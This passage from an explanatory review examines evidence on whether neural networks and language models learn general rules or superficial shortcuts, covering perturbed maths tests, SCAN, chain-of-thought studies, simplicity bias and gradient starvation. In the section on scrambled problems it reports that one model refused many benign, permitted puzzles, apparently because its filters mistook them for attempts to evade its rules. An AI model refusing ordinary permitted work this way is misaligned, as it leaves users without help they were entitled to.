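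- **Text in a grid.** They wrote the problem along a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth across rows or columns.

The researchers explained in the prompt how to recover the original problem, except for the double negatives, which need no decoding. They ran each problem 8 times on the three commercial models and 16 times on the five open-weight ones, which anyone can download.

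GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two of the open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to get round its rules. They did not test this explanation, but whatever the cause, a refusal is not evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem.

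All the models coped relatively well with changed words, which is evidence against the idea that they merely match the wording of familiar problems. The open-weight models did much worse on transformations that broke words into letters, and some scored zero. Tokenization is one likely reason. A token often covers a whole word or several letters, so scrambling the letters gives the model an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. These models may therefore have failed at decoding the text rather than at the mathematics.

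Even strong models had trouble with certain layouts. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across rows, but 65% when it ran up and down columns. To a person these are nearly the same puzzle, though the second is more tedious. Golikov and colleagues describe the decoding as trivial for anyone with pen and paper, but they report no test of people. They counted an answer as wrong if the model reached a limit of 32,000 tokens. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on problems arranged around a rectangle and solved none of them, so the limit probably cut some attempts short.

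### Typing errors and disrupted chains of thought

Typing errors are far more common than problems written around the edge of a rectangle. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one letter in a tenth of the words, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key, as in "expkains", or swapping it with the letter next to it, as in "meltde". For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen a prompt without corrupting any words. They used GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense. The table shows average accuracy (%) across all four.

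| Model | Clean text | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 91 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 91 | 76 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 80 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87 | 73 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 55 | 54 |

Fillers barely lowered the smaller models' performance, so longer prompts did not cause the drop. GPT-5.4's performance fell more when it reasoned first than when it answered directly.

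These results seem to conflict with those of Golikov and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on text that was much more badly scrambled. The model had instructions for decoding the scrambled problems but no warning about the typing errors. It may be able to repair corrupted text when told to, yet often fail to do so on its own. But the tests also used different questions, so nobody has isolated the effect of the instructions.

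The typing errors may also have made some questions impossible. Zhu and colleagues report that corrupted numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K. A reader can easily correct "expkains" but can't tell that 85 was originally 58. Corrupted numbers would also help explain why spell-checking and asking models to repair the text did not reliably restore their scores. Golsefid, by contrast, required every misspelled problem to keep its original numbers, and her stronger models held up well. The two studies used different models, but researchers who test typing errors should leave the numbers unchanged.

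Researchers can also interfere with a chain of thought after a model has begun to write it. Golikov and colleagues cite two 2026 studies as evidence that inserted errors can still disrupt a model's reasoning: *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, and *Fragile Thoughts* by Aravindan and Kejriwal. This weakness differs from relying on surface features of a question, because the model may have understood the question before the interference. People can also make mistakes if someone alters their working halfway through a calculation.

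A milder form of interference comes from the model's own earlier work. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated, unaltered AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem after solving others, while the commercial models were less affected. Since the text of the final problem had not changed, unfamiliar wording cannot explain these failures. They suggest that some open-weight models do not reliably use a skill that they show when given the problem alone.

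### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a particular test. A child who knows how to add may get a sum wrong because the teacher read it out too quietly. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. A machine may fail because of a limit on how it takes in a problem or gives its answer, and a person under the same limit might fail too.

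Firestone recommended giving machines the limits that people have, giving people the limits that machines have, or adapting the task so that each can show its abilities. For example, image networks confidently give abstract patterns labels that people would not. But when Zhou and Firestone asked people in 2019 to guess which label a machine would choose for such a pattern, the participants did much better than chance. Part of the apparent difference arose because the machine had to choose a label, while people could normally say that they saw nothing.

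The distinction applies to several of the tests on language models. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals count as poor performance, but they are not evidence of poor competence. A model that processes text as tokens is at a disadvantage when a test scrambles letters, as a person would be if the test were in faint print. If a model writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but loses its place after 40 moves, its list of moves understates its competence.

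But if every failure is blamed on performance rather than ability, no test can show that a model lacks an ability. Crediting every success to the training data has the same flaw, because then no test could show that a model has the ability. Either explanation needs evidence in each case. Someone who blames the format should show that the model succeeds on the same problem in a different format. Lawsen did this for the Tower of Hanoi, though with few trials and on a task the model may have solved from memory. It is hard to see what limit on input or output would make a model subtract the small kiwis in the kiwi problem.

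*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a review by Song, Han and Goodman, makes a related distinction among failures that stem from a model's basic design, weaknesses in particular fields, and inconsistent answers to slightly altered questions. The same wrong answer could belong to any of these groups, so even a long list of failures does not establish that they share the single cause Marcus proposed.

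### People and models on the same problems

People's reasoning also depends on features that don't affect whether an argument is valid. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, although it does not follow from the premises. Psychologists call this a content effect.

In *Language Models, like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models and people. One task was to judge whether a conclusion follows, as in the example about roses. Another was the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. For example, the cards might show D, K, 3 and 7, and the rule might be that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, because only these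 could break the rule, but most people pick D and 3. They do much better when the rule is about something familiar, such as the legal drinking age.

Both people and models reasoned more accurately when the content of a problem supported the logical answer. So worse performance on abstract problems than on familiar ones does not alone show that a model reasons more superficially than people do. On the Wason task, however, people did much worse than the larger models and made different errors. The models had also learned from text written by people, and may have picked up human habits of reasoning from it. If so, the similarity does not show that people and networks learn in the same way.

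Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues have found cases in which people cope with unfamiliar material much better than language models do. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave both people and models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" They then rearranged the alphabet and gave the new order in the question. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models of the time did much worse. Marcus's explanation predicts this pattern, because the rule stayed the same and only the order of the letters was new.

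Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the rearranged puzzles also require a solver to count positions in an unfamiliar list, and that language models were bad at this kind of counting. In their tests, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved such puzzles about as well as people. Letting the model run code follows Firestone's third recommendation, to adapt the task. If counting was the obstacle, the earlier models may have grasped the analogy but failed to apply it. A critic can answer that applying a rule to a new alphabet is part of understanding it, and that people did so without running code.

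A model can also score well without finding the intended rule. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few coloured grids change and must apply the same change to a new grid. Each puzzle is built around a simple concept such as "inside" or "above". The study asked for both the finished grid and a description of the rule. When the grids came as text, the best models rivalled people in accuracy, but their rules relied more often than people's on surface features that happened to fit the examples. When the grids came as images, the models' accuracy dropped sharply, yet many of the rules they described were the intended ones.

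So accuracy overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts in one format and underestimated it in the other. The first result supports Marcus in a way that a fall in scores cannot, because it reveals superficial rules behind correct answers. That support depends on whether the models actually used the rules they described. In the second result, the same models found the intended concept but failed to apply it. This uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses, which many researchers call jagged intelligence, makes it risky to use any single score to infer what a model has learned.

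### What a fair test needs

A fair test of Marcus's claim must give people and models the same instructions, time, and tools, such as paper or a program. Without such a comparison, researchers have to assume that an alteration would not trouble a competent person. That assumption is safe for a change of names, but less safe for text wound around a rectangle or a sentence about donated loaves.

The alteration should also leave the problem equally hard. Extra conditions, longer solutions and decoding all add difficulty. If people do as badly as the model on the altered version, the added difficulty probably explains the model's failure better than unfamiliarity does. If people do much better than the model, the researchers still need to check that the model received the problem in a form it could read.

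Contamination can distort the comparison even when nobody alters a problem. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. They suggest that the 2024 problems may have been in the training data. Scrambling an old problem does not fully solve this, because a model that decodes part of it may recognise the rest. Changing the numbers or writing new problems is safer, provided that researchers recheck the difficulty.

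Finally, researchers need repeated runs and enough different problems. A model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so a single mistake, such as the answer of 185 kiwis, shows that an error is possible but not how common it is. Repeated runs give a better estimate of the error rate, but only on the questions chosen. The two years of AIME contain only 60 problems in total, so even 16 runs of each would leave some doubt about how a model would do on other problems.

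## Experiments that control what a network has seen

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial language model was trained on, so they can't rule out contamination. Researchers avoid this problem by training a network from scratch on examples they have chosen. They then know which test items are new and can work out which rules the examples support. But the networks and tasks in these experiments are usually small.

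### Copying even numbers

In 1997, Marcus trained networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns the number it receives. Each input and output unit stood for one binary digit. The number 7, for example, turned on the units for 4, 2 and 1. After training on some even numbers, the networks could copy those and other even numbers, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network answered 14. Adding units or layers did not help, nor did first training the network on odd numbers in a different context.

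In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110, so the network copied three digits correctly and got the last one wrong. The way training changes a weight explains why:

change in weight = −η × e × a

Here η is a small constant that sets the step size, e is the share of the error that backpropagation assigns to the receiving unit, and a is the activity of the sending unit. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input unit was always off during training. Because its a was always 0, its outgoing weights kept their random starting values. The last output unit should also have been off in every example, so training pushed it towards 0 whatever the other digits were. When 15 turned on the last input unit for the first time, the signal passed through untrained weights to an output unit that had been trained only to stay off.

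The examples fit two rules equally well. One is to copy every digit, and the other is to copy every digit except the last and then write 0. People choose the first because they assume all the digits work alike. This network's design doesn't build in that assumption, because each output unit has its own weights and learns separately.

A designer can build in the assumption that all the digits follow the same rule by making them share one set of weights. The network then learns from the other digits to map 1 to 1 and 0 to 0, and it does the same for the last digit. Convolution similarly shares weights across positions in an image. But a network with shared weights could not learn to round down to the nearest even number, which is the other rule that fits the examples. A designer can instead add odd numbers to the training set, so that the last output unit has to follow its input.

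A third repair changes how the network receives the number. Suppose it gets the number as a single quantity x and computes w × x. Training on even numbers will bring w to 1, and the network will copy 15 perfectly. On the number line, this is interpolation because 15 lies between 14 and 16, but in binary digits 15 lies outside the training space. How far a problem is from the training examples therefore depends partly on how the network represents it. This complicates any claim that networks work only near their data, because a network with many layers can learn its own representations.

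### Learning to jump twice

A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether neural networks could do the same. They built SCAN, a miniature language of 13 words whose commands translate into sequences built from six actions. "Jump left" means LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP. Words such as "and", "after", "opposite" and "around" bring the number of possible commands to 20,910.

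They used recurrent networks, which were the standard design for translation at the time. These networks read a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one by one. They tried 180 variants and trained each one five times. The table gives the average accuracy of the best variant on each test.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8 |
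| "Turn left" alone, other verbs in all combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3 |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8 |
| "Jump" alone, other verbs in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2 |

On the random test, one network scored about 93% after seeing only 4% of the commands. However, most of the new commands joined two familiar phrases with "and" or "after", so the network mainly had to combine phrases it already knew.

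The results for "turn left" and "jump" were very different, although the two tests look the same. The action LTURN appears in the answer to every command containing "left", so the networks saw it in many combinations even when the verb "turn left" always stood alone. JUMP appeared only as the whole answer to a one-word command. In longer answers, the correct action was always something other than JUMP, so the networks were never trained to produce it there, much like the last digit in Marcus's experiment.

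Lake and Baroni accept that the "jump" test may be too hard, because nothing shows the network that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They therefore added a few combinations containing "jump" to the training data. With 8 of these, accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38%, and with 32 it reached 88%. Thirty-two is a small number among thousands of possible commands, but a person would probably need none, though Lake and Baroni assumed this and did not test it.

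One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the first command would be unlikely to fail on the second, so the network probably did not reach 90% accuracy on "turn left" by using the rule a person would use.

A follow-up study, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), showed networks every word in many combinations during training and withheld only certain arrangements, such as "jump around right". Recurrent networks still failed. Convolutional networks did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were not systematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules either. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

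Failure on longer commands is weaker evidence, since people also make more mistakes as a task gets longer. The networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to continue to the right length, its accuracy rose from 21% to 60%. It still did much worse on the longest sequences than on those just beyond the training range.

### Training on a new language every time

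In 2017, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn general rules if it trained in many environments with similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) with a method called meta-learning for compositionality, which trains a network to learn new tasks, instead of training it on a single task.

The network trains on a long series of episodes, each of which gives it a few worked examples in a small invented language and then a new command to translate. The words change meaning between episodes. If "dax" means a red circle in one episode, it may mean a green circle or "three times" in another, so memorising its meaning is useless. To do well, the network has to infer the meaning from the current examples and combine it with the other words. Nobody programs this procedure into the network, which is an ordinary transformer,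 the design behind today's language models, trained by standard gradient descent.

The network was about as accurate as people who received the same kind of examples. It also made some typical human mistakes, but its training had included examples of those mistakes, so the resemblance is less striking. On SCAN, the method almost eliminated errors with new verbs such as "jump". It still failed when the answers were longer or the sentence structures more complex than those in training.

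Marcus had cited SCAN in 2018 as evidence that networks struggle with rules that people find easy. But the standard network that succeeded with "jump" learned to treat a new word much like a variable, without the symbolic component he recommended. Such networks can therefore represent and learn this behavior, though the 2017 failure shows that they will not necessarily learn it from examples that would be enough for a person.

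Marcus can reply that the episodes merely enlarged the training space. By the end of training, the network was used to new words with unfamiliar meanings. Its failure on longer answers, which it had not practised producing, supports this reply. But people have also had years of practice at learning new words, so comparing them with a network that has had none may exaggerate the difference.

### Chain of thought on invented problems

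The networks in SCAN had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes them out might do better, because it can handle one operation at a time. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with strings of letters and two operations. F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end of the string. Each problem gives a string and two operations to apply, and the model writes out the result of the first operation before giving its answer.

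In one example, a model had trained only on problems with F1 followed by F2. Asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC after the first step. It then applied F2 and answered HFCU, although a second F1 would have restored HUSP. The second operation had always been F2 in training, so the model could ignore its label there without making mistakes.

A fairer test trained models on three of the four possible pairs of operations and held back the fourth. When the missing pair was F2 followed by F2, the models always got the first step right but gave the right final answer only 0.01% of the time. The training data included F2 as both a first and a second operation, but whenever F2 came first, F1 came second, so again the models did not need to use the second label. Training on a great many strings did not make up for the missing pair.

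Zhao and colleagues also report scores of zero when the test used an operation that had never appeared in training. Those scores are weak evidence about reasoning, because nobody could know what the operation does without an example or an explanation.

Models failed completely when the length of the problems changed. Those trained on four-letter strings got nothing right with two, three, five or six letters, and often gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter problem. Those trained on two-step problems also failed on one-step problems. Mixing lengths during training helped, as one would expect if the original training data had given no reason to treat length as variable.

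The researchers tested changes of format by inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the problem. Accuracy fell steeply, but some of these changes also altered the task. For example, deleting one of two operations turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem, so the length changes as well as the format.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem, which in simplified form states that

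test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more examples

where B is the largest possible error on one item and Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the training and test distributions differ. This is an upper limit, so it allows a model to fail on unfamiliar problems without implying that it will. When no test item could have come from the training distribution, Δ is 1, and the limit is at least 2B. Since the error can never exceed B, the theorem then tells us nothing. The experiments have to carry the argument alone.

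In one of those experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained a model further on about 0.015% of the data it had not seen, and it quickly mastered new operations. They call such training a patch that slightly enlarges the familiar region. That may be right, but the model learned from a tiny sample how to treat the rest, which suggests, more hopefully, that most of what it needed was already in place. The improvement was much more local when the researchers changed the letters instead of the operations.

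### Mazes with the wrong working

If chains of thought only imitate the training text, why do they help at all? Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studied this question using mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch to write out a search of the maze and then a path from start to goal. The training searches came from A*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly explores whichever square looks most likely to lie on the shortest route. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every step that a network wrote.

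The researchers then shuffled the searches among the training mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but the search before that path came from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of new mazes for which each network found a valid path. "Caves" are open layouts made by a different method from the training mazes.

| Training mazes | Search shown in training | Same kind of maze | Caves |
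|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None, only the path | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | From another maze | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| With random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| With random walls | From another maze | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Networks trained on the wrong searches did at least as well as those trained on the right ones. They usually found a valid path even though they never wrote a valid search. Their advantage on mazes with random walls remained when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start.

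Networks trained on correct searches did not always rely on them either. On mazes with random walls, about a fifth of the correct paths followed an invalid search. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised accuracy from 56% to 89%, while the share of correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81% to 43%.

Nobody has fully explained why an irrelevant search helps. Writing more text may give the network more computation before it has to commit to a path. Accuracy dipped when the training set mixed correct and exchanged searches, and the group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), suggests that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one. Some mathematical results explain why intermediate steps can make a problem easier to learn, but they concern steps relevant to the answer.

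A model's chain of thought, whether or not it makes sense, does not prove that the model reasoned sensibly or that it used a crude shortcut. The networks in this experiment solved new mazes after writing nonsense. The one trained on random walls with the wrong searches did even better on caves than on the kind of maze it had practised, so what it learned was not confined to one kind of layout.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tried a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, and describe the results as largely consistent with the others, but the figures look different. Exchanged searches, which were irrelevant to their mazes, brought no clear benefit over showing only the path, while correct searches usually helped. After further training on 50,000 mazes without loops, the model found paths in at least 98% of similar mazes, whichever searches it had seen, or none at all. On mazes with long corridors, it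 found paths in 99% after training with correct searches, 77% with exchanged searches and 78% with paths alone. In caves, exchanged searches gave the worst result, 38% against 62% for paths alone. The researchers note that Qwen may already have been trained on mazes, which would explain how it did so well without any search.

### A puzzle model that fails on the easiest boards

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order. The training text was a million random boards, each followed by a solving program's moves. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. It could not have memorised them, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

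Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. The model made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed the same way on a board that was already solved, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million training boards would probably include none. The model had therefore almost certainly never seen a text in which the correct continuation right after the board was the end-of-game mark.

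Yet every solution in the training text included an almost solved board just before the last move. The model had made that last move correctly many times, but always after a long series of earlier moves. It apparently had not learned a general rule for choosing the next move from the current position, however that position arose. Chollet's view predicts this kind of failure on simple but unfamiliar problems. Still, this is one small model, and its training left out easy starting boards. The obvious next test would be to add some.

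### From small networks to large ones

Meta-learning for compositionality is evidence that ordinary training can teach a network to use a new word in new combinations. SCAN is evidence that a network can fail to find a rule even when the examples would be enough for a person to find it. Neither conclusion depends on the networks being large, since one clear case is enough to disprove the claim that networks never learn such rules or the claim that they always do.

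It is harder to say how often a large language model will fail in the same way. The basic mechanism should still operate, because training does not push a network of any size to use information that never affects the right answer, and making the network larger does not add examples in which that information matters. Zhao and colleagues found much the same failures in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, but all of these models had trained on the same narrow problems.

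Pretraining adds relevant examples. Ordinary writing often introduces a new name or technical term and then uses it in new sentences. Predicting such text gives a model incidental practice similar to Lake and Baroni's episodes. A large model may therefore interpret "dax twice" correctly, even though a network trained only on SCAN fails. That success would not show that the model also handles longer problems or unfamiliar structures, which remained difficult after meta-learning.

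The two studies that included pretrained models got different results. After Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B further on their letter problems, the models got 8.5% and 0.01% of the missing combinations right. Broad earlier training did not protect them, nor did it protect the robot model π0 when Xing and colleagues trained it further on narrow data. But the further training on letter problems was also narrow and ran for 24,000 steps, so the results show more about the effect of such training than about what the models could do before it. In the maze study, the pretrained model behaved differently from the small networks, and the most surprising result largely disappeared.

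The small experiments are therefore most useful for finding possible causes of failure. To find out whether the same causes operate in a large model, researchers would have to remove a particular kind of combination from its pretraining data, retrain it and test it on the combinations they removed. This would be much more expensive than training a network on SCAN, but it would let researchers test a model of current scale while knowing what it had seen.

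## Why training finds superficial rules, and when it cannot

In many of the experiments so far, more than one rule fitted the training examples, and the network learned one that its designers had not intended. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. Both rules give the right move on every page, so they have the same training error. Testing on held-back pages would not show which rule the network had learned, because those pages have arrows too.

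This situation is an example of underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examine in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Something other than the examples has to determine which rule the model learns. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner can succeed without assumptions about how the training situations relate to the test situations. To explain deep learning's failures in particular, we need to know which rules gradient descent tends to find first.

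### A worked example with two features

Logistic regression is like a neural network with no layers between the inputs and the output, so its training is easy to follow by hand. Suppose that every example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The shortcut feature equals 5y and the true feature equals y, so both always match the label. The model computes

score = w₁ × shortcut + w₂ × true feature

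and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. There is no bias term, which would add a constant to the score. Any weights for which 5w₁ + w₂ is above zero classify all the training examples correctly. The weights (1, 0) do so with the shortcut alone, and (0, 1) with the true feature alone.

The model gives the correct label a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−y × score)). Its error on an example is 1 minus that probability. Each training step changes a weight by the average, over the examples, of

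learning rate × error × y × feature

With both weights at zero, the error is 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step sets the weights to 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.25 and 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. An example whose label is +1 but whose shortcut feature is reversed to −5 then scores −1.25 + 0.05 = −1.20, so the model gets it wrong. Further training makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, because every step raises the weights in the same ratio of five to one.

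Training favoured the shortcut because it was larger, and would have favoured the true feature if that had been larger instead. Gradient descent does not favour superficial features as such, but a network often responds most readily to superficial features, such as a colour or a familiar background.

Suppose next that the shortcut has the wrong sign in 5% of the training examples. The first step gives weights of 0.225 and 0.05, so the model still relies mainly on the shortcut and gets the misleading examples wrong. But the shortcut alone no longer fits all the data. To get every example right, w₂ must be more than five times the absolute value of w₁.

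Mathematicians have proved that when some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on such a model gradually approaches the maximum-margin solution, the balance of weights that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Here that solution uses only the true feature, because any weight on the shortcut would lower the scores of either the ordinary examples or the misleading ones.

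The approach is slow, however. At the same learning rate, the model needs more than 200 steps before it gets the misleading examples right. Until then, it scores 95% on an ordinary test, which could easily satisfy a developer. The shortcut's weight rises to about 0.5, then falls and levels off near 0.29. The true feature's weight keeps growing, but ever more slowly, and would take about half a million steps to reach 10. If the shortcut misled in half the examples instead, its weight would stay at zero from the first step. How soon variety helps therefore depends on how often the data contradict the shortcut.

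### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied which features full networks learn when any one of several would be enough to classify the examples. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the two classes. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie on one side, but more are needed if positive and negative examples alternate in bands.

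In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a vehicle underneath. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified these images with 100% accuracy. Swapping the vehicles between images did not change their answers, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%, so the four networks did not use the vehicles because the digits were enough, not because the vehicles were too hard to learn.

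Shah and colleagues also proved that, after a few steps of training on a simple artificial dataset, a network with one hidden layer puts far more weight on the simple feature than on the complex one, even though both predict the label perfectly. The theorem covers only networks of this kind, with a specified loss function, random starting weights and dataset. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature more rigorously, but also studies networks with one hidden layer. The evidence for deeper networks comes from experiments.

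The most troubling of these experiments resembles the worked example in which 5% of cases are misleading. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature that predicted 95% of the labels and several complex features that each predicted all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers removed that feature, similar networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

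The networks classified between 98% and 99.9% of their training examples correctly, so they must have fitted many of the exceptions to the simple rule, presumably by memorising them. The logistic model can fit the exceptions only by using the true feature. A network large enough to memorise them doesn't need to learn the rule that explains them, so a few exceptions may help it less than they help the logistic model. Shah and colleagues tried a wide range of training settings without success, though they don't claim that no setting would work.

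Real images can show the same pattern. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify images in which fine texture matters most, such as tissue samples and textiles. The networks relied mainly on gradual changes of brightness across the image, which often come from shading or the camera. When the researchers removed these changes from both the training and the test images, accuracy rose by up to 10%, and by up to 40% on test images with artificial fog. Since the networks did better without this cue, they must have been relying on it at the expense of better ones.

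The gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of everyday photographs, was only 0.6%, so the strength of the effect varies greatly with the kind of image. Large models pretrained on other data sometimes avoided the problem, but not always. The problem can also occur without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can do harm even in balanced data, if one group of examples is harder for the model than another.

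Large networks have enough weights to memorise random labels, yet they usually do well on new examples of a familiar kind. A common explanation is this same bias towards learning simple rules first. The bias is therefore harmful only when the simplest rule that fits the training data is not the intended one. This supports Marcus's observation that networks extract superficial patterns, but whether this is a fault depends on the data.

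### How one feature stops another from being learned

The worked example also shows why a network may stop learning once it has found a shortcut. After the first step, the logistic model gives the correct label a probability of 0.79, so its error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.21. The second step therefore adds only 0.021 to the weight of the true feature, compared with 0.049 without the shortcut. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, because frequent features reduce the error signal available for learning rarer ones.

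Pezeshki and colleagues define it precisely. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data, and let z₂ be how strongly the network responds to a second feature once training has finished. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second. They prove this for two classes and two features that interact during training, when the first feature is stronger and the network is so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights. The proof covers only this idealised network, and the evidence for ordinary ones is again experimental.

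In one experiment, a network had to sort photographs of celebrities by hair colour. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. The network correctly classified 95% of all the test photographs but only 40% of those in its worst group, the blond men. Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty for large output scores, which they call spectral decoupling. It stops the network from becoming very confident based on one feature, so the error signal for other features persists. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 83%, while overall accuracy fell to 92%.

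A second experiment trained a network to tell low digits from high ones. The digits were coloured, and colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. The network scored 24% on the test with ordinary training and 68% with spectral decoupling. But the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the examples, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so relying on it was reasonable given only the training data. The researchers also acknowledge that they used the test conditions to tune every method, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut could not do.

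In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) report that a network learned the colour of such digits quickly and their shape only later. Random noise in the images made the network rely more on colour, while calculating each training step from a smaller batch of examples, which makes the steps more erratic, made it rely on colour less. They also prove that steps calculated from all the examples at once favour the shortcut, while steps from small batches favour the intended feature. The proof assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, which is a strong assumption about a network that is still learning.

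Their definition of a shortcut is also very broad. If a perfectly reliable feature exists, any classifier that makes mistakes has a shortcut by this definition, so finding one is weak evidence that the classifier's rules are superficial.

The damage is spread across the network, so a developer cannot repair it in one place. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained different blocks of the same image network on data with and without a shortcut. The early layers did damage mostly by picking up the shortcut, and the later ones mostly by losing useful features. The pattern varied so much between datasets and network designs that they doubt a general remedy is possible.

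### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to avoid failing when conditions change.

A causal model records which variables affect which others, and how strongly. One can use it to calculate the effects of an intervention, an outside change to one or more of the variables. An agent's regret is how far its average score falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret stays below a small amount δ after every intervention in a large set, an observer can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. The model's errors shrink in proportion to δ, reaching zero for a perfect agent.

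An agent's decisions can reveal its model. For example, an agent guesses each morning, without looking, whether a street is wet, and scores a point if it is right. The street is wet on 20% of days. Someone then hoses it down on a randomly chosen share p of days and tells the agent what p is. The chance of a wet street becomes p + (1 − p) × 0.2, which reaches one half when p is 0.375. A perfect agent switches its guess from "dry" to "wet" at that point, so an observer who sees where the switch happens can work out the 20%. The observer can repeat the test with a roof over the street to learn how much of the wetness comes from rain. The proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole model.

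The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **The agent's decision does not affect the environment.** This includes tasks such as classifying images and predicting the weather, but excludes most games and robots. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to such tasks.
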